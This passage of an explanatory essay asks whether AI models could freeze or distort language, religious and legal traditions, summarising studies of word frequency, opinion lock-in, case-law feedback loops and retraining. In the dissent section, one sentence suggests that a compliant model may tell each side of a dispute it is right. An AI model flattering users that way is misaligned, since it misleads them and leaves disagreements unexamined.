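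To avoid this problem, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) used unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. It compared about 11 million words from before 2022 with the same amount from after it. Of the 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common and 6 became less common. On a weighted average, the frequency of these 20 words rose by about 23 per cent, while their synonyms' frequency barely changed.

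The results for single words are less consistent. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which could be chance, and "crucial" became significantly rarer. "Align" rose by 37 per cent, but people on technology podcasts may simply have talked more about aligning AI with human values. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall shift.

If ChatGPT did spread "delve", it broke one of the toy model's assumptions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports that the training text does not explain why models overuse such words, and that the likelier source is a later stage in which people rate the model's answers. ChatGPT would then have given speakers a new habit that it learned from raters who may not belong to their community. In the same way, AI could add its own preferences to a religious or legal tradition, as well as slow the tradition's development.

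### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Word choice is weak evidence about belief. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which models shifted people's opinions through joint writing, search and conversation. Most of these experiments measured only the models' influence on people, and many took place in laboratories. Qiu and colleagues ask what happens when models also learn from the people they influence.

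In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations, combines them with the system's summary of everyone's beliefs, and reports the result back to the system. People treat the summary as independent evidence although it already includes their own views, so they count those views twice. The next summary then includes the double-counted views. Suppose the system gives each person's stated confidence a weight λ₁, and each person gives the system's a weight λ₂. The group is certain to miss the truth permanently if

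(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Confidence then roughly doubles each round, while new observations arrive at a constant rate, so new observations soon have almost no influence compared with the beliefs of the early rounds. When the left side is below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so lock-in may not be inevitable for a system with millions of users, even though the formula seems to imply that it is. In their example, people also never talk to each other and can all observe the quantity's true value, whereas members of a religious community do talk to each other and have no agreed way to measure which reading is right.

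Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI language model, giving them differing views on a question from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy acted as an authority that summarised all the views and sent the summary back, and each agent revised its view according to an assigned level of trust. On one question, about the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents started in two camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, almost all of them were close to 0.9.

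The groups also ended near one extreme on the other three questions. Averaging alone would have left the Ginsburg group near the middle, so GPT-4.1-Nano's own tendencies probably contributed. The agents received no new evidence and had no one else to consult. The simulation therefore illustrates how lock-in could happen but doesn't show how likely it is.

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Software extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. If the whole tree has T concepts, and the smallest branch containing concepts u and v has T(u,v), the diversity of a set of messages is

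D = 1 − log(average of T / T(u,v)) / log T,

where the average covers random pairs of concepts from the messages. D is 1 when the concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are identical.

Over the year, the diversity of concepts to do with morality, politics or religion fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The clearer result is that when the website switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in diversity turned downwards in all three cases the researchers could test. They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for user, date, language and other factors. The estimated effect of a switch was negative on all six measures of diversity, but statistically significant on only two.

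Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and are not sure why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks and so draw more messages about them. What people type also reflects what they want help with, which may have little to do with what they believe. Randomised trials would provide much stronger evidence, and Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run them.

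### Whether case law could stop changing

In common-law systems, judges make part of the law by deciding cases, often using arguments from lawyers' briefs. *Changing All the Time* (Norum, 2023) describes how AI could turn this process into a loop. A model learns from published briefs and opinions, lawyers file the arguments it writes, judges adopt some of them, and the resulting opinions become training data for the next model. Norum's evidence is a thought experiment about a fictional "LegalBot" and an opening statement written by an early ChatGPT, so the loop is a forecast.

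Norum also thinks that AI could speed up legal change. A program that reads every state's decisions could detect a new rule in two states and generate arguments for it in a third. The law would become more uniform more quickly. This danger is different from freezing, but once every state has adopted a rule, courts have fewer rival rules to learn from.

Catanzaro makes the harshest version of the argument in *The Dead Law Theory* (2026), which holds that models predict probable words without access to their meaning, so using them to interpret law is a category error that better technology cannot fix. Catanzaro also predicts that as AI-written text fills the training data for later models, marginal claims, "those upon which life and liberty depend", will disappear first. If so, doctrine would lose a source of change, because many new doctrines begin as claims that most lawyers reject. But developers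 can limit this kind of model collapse by keeping human-written text in the training data, and courts publish dissents, which preserve many losing arguments.

Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, expects AI to affect legal change unevenly. Judges can develop the law only when disputes reach them. Cheaper contract drafting would lead people to write more complete contracts and have fewer disputes, while cheaper litigation would give them less reason to settle. AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw* uses the same reasoning to predict faster change in tort law, which deals with injuries between people who rarely have a contract, and an uncertain outcome for property and contract law. This is economic theory without data, and it concerns only the number of cases, which may rise without courts changing the rules they apply.

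Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, ran a small simulation that comes closer to a test. They asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide *Dobbs* (2022), on abortion, and *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), on race in university admissions, two cases in which the US Supreme Court had rejected its own earlier positions. When given no method, both models kept the precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to apply originalism, which reads the Constitution by its original meaning, both overruled the same precedents. Both models also consistently changed their answers in response to standard counterarguments.

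The default answers are consistent with the fear that AI would preserve existing doctrine, and a busy judge who does not specify a method will get them. But both precedents were also the liberal position, so the simulation does not show whether the model was following precedent or a political leaning. Including a case in which the Court had overturned a conservative precedent would have helped distinguish the two. A model that changes its answer in response to standard objections would also do little to preserve old doctrine.

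Coan and Surden conclude that AI moves human judgement to other stages, such as choosing a model and wording the question. The choice of model can decide the result. The Third Amendment limits the quartering of soldiers in private homes, and they asked whether it would stop a governor from moving into one. ChatGPT answered no and Claude answered yes. The models date from 2024, and later ones may be more consistent, but such disagreement between models would make it harder for one reading to become dominant.

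### Why a tradition may hold its own

Communities can also change their readings while AI models still give the old ones. *Dobbs* reversed a fifty-year-old interpretation of the Constitution that a great deal of legal writing relied on. In the toy model, a ruling like this moves the community directly, and the AI system copies the new position after its usual delay. There is plenty of historical evidence that courts and popes can move a community this way, but most of it dates from before judges and church officials could consult chatbots. A formal reversal also often follows years of informal argument, which AI could slow.

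Ritual and in-person teaching also continue without AI. People learn to pray largely by praying with others, and Barna found that pastors use AI mostly behind the scenes. No study has measured how much this protects a community from AI's influence. A sermon delivered in person can still contain an interpretation that came from a chatbot the day before. Ritual also resists change from any source, so it may be better at limiting AI's influence than at keeping a tradition from stagnating.

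Dissent is more promising, because dissenters have a motive to reject the common answer. If MacIntyre is right that vital traditions consist partly of conflict, they should have many dissenters. The agents in the lock-in simulation all consulted one authority, but in real disputes people can ask a model for arguments against the majority. In the hot-car case, ChatGPT did not end the disagreement, because both sides found queries that suited them. This is only one case, and it also suggests a different risk, that a compliant model will tell each side it is right and leave both with less reason to answer the other.

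Communities have lived through earlier technologies that fixed their texts. Anderson and colleagues note that printing helped standardise written language, yet languages kept changing. American legislatures have replaced much of the common law with codes and statutes, but Norum points out that nearly every court still relies on the common law to interpret them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the general-purpose tools of the common law are also the best means of governing new technology, from the printing press to ChatGPT. If so, old doctrines can adapt to circumstances their makers did not foresee.

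Roman law is a historical counterexample. According to an essay from the Federalist Society, it lost its moral force once it was binding because of who had declared it rather than because it was right. People in much of the empire ignored it, and legal stagnation followed. Lawyers would be making a similar change if they accepted a reading because a model gave it, without examining the reasons. Print is also an imperfect precedent for AI, because a book does not change in response to its readers before they consult it again.

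Shalizi questions whether borrowing formulas from a machine departs from tradition. His slides quote the historian Jacques Barzun, who described intellect as intelligence that a community has stored in habits, signs and chains of reasoning, so that its members need not work everything out again. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which took successive acts of intelligence to create but which people now simply use. The slides also cite Albert Lord's *The Singer of Tales*, a study of epic singers who composed long poems from stock phrases as they performed, and whose songs varied from one performance to the next.

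This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that formulas prevent change. But the slides contain no new data on AI's influence. The comparison with the singers is also incomplete, because many singers in many places altered the formulas independently, whereas a few models supply much the same phrases to millions of people.

The mathematics of retraining also offers some support for resilience. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers data that combine a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, with the model's own influence. In the simplest case, each retrained model is

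f(t+1) = αf* + βf(t),

where f* is the signal, α its strength and β the strength of the model's influence. If β is between 0 and 1, retraining converges to f* multiplied by α/(1 − β), whatever the first model was. The size of the result may be wrong, but the ranking of the alternatives matches the signal. Hardt proves that suitable changes to the training procedure preserve this result when β is larger.

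Convergence can be very slow. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90 per cent of the initial error takes 22 rounds. Hardt also analyses language models whose developers keep all the earlier AI-written text. If a tenth of the text added each round comes from the stable source, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the process has already run.

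Hardt shows that retraining can still remove the first model's influence when the signal drifts, as a living tradition's would, though the retraining may never settle. For a community, the signal is what its members would argue, decide and practise without consulting AI. The proofs require that signal to be greater than zero, so they do not cover a community where everyone asks a model before working out a reading.
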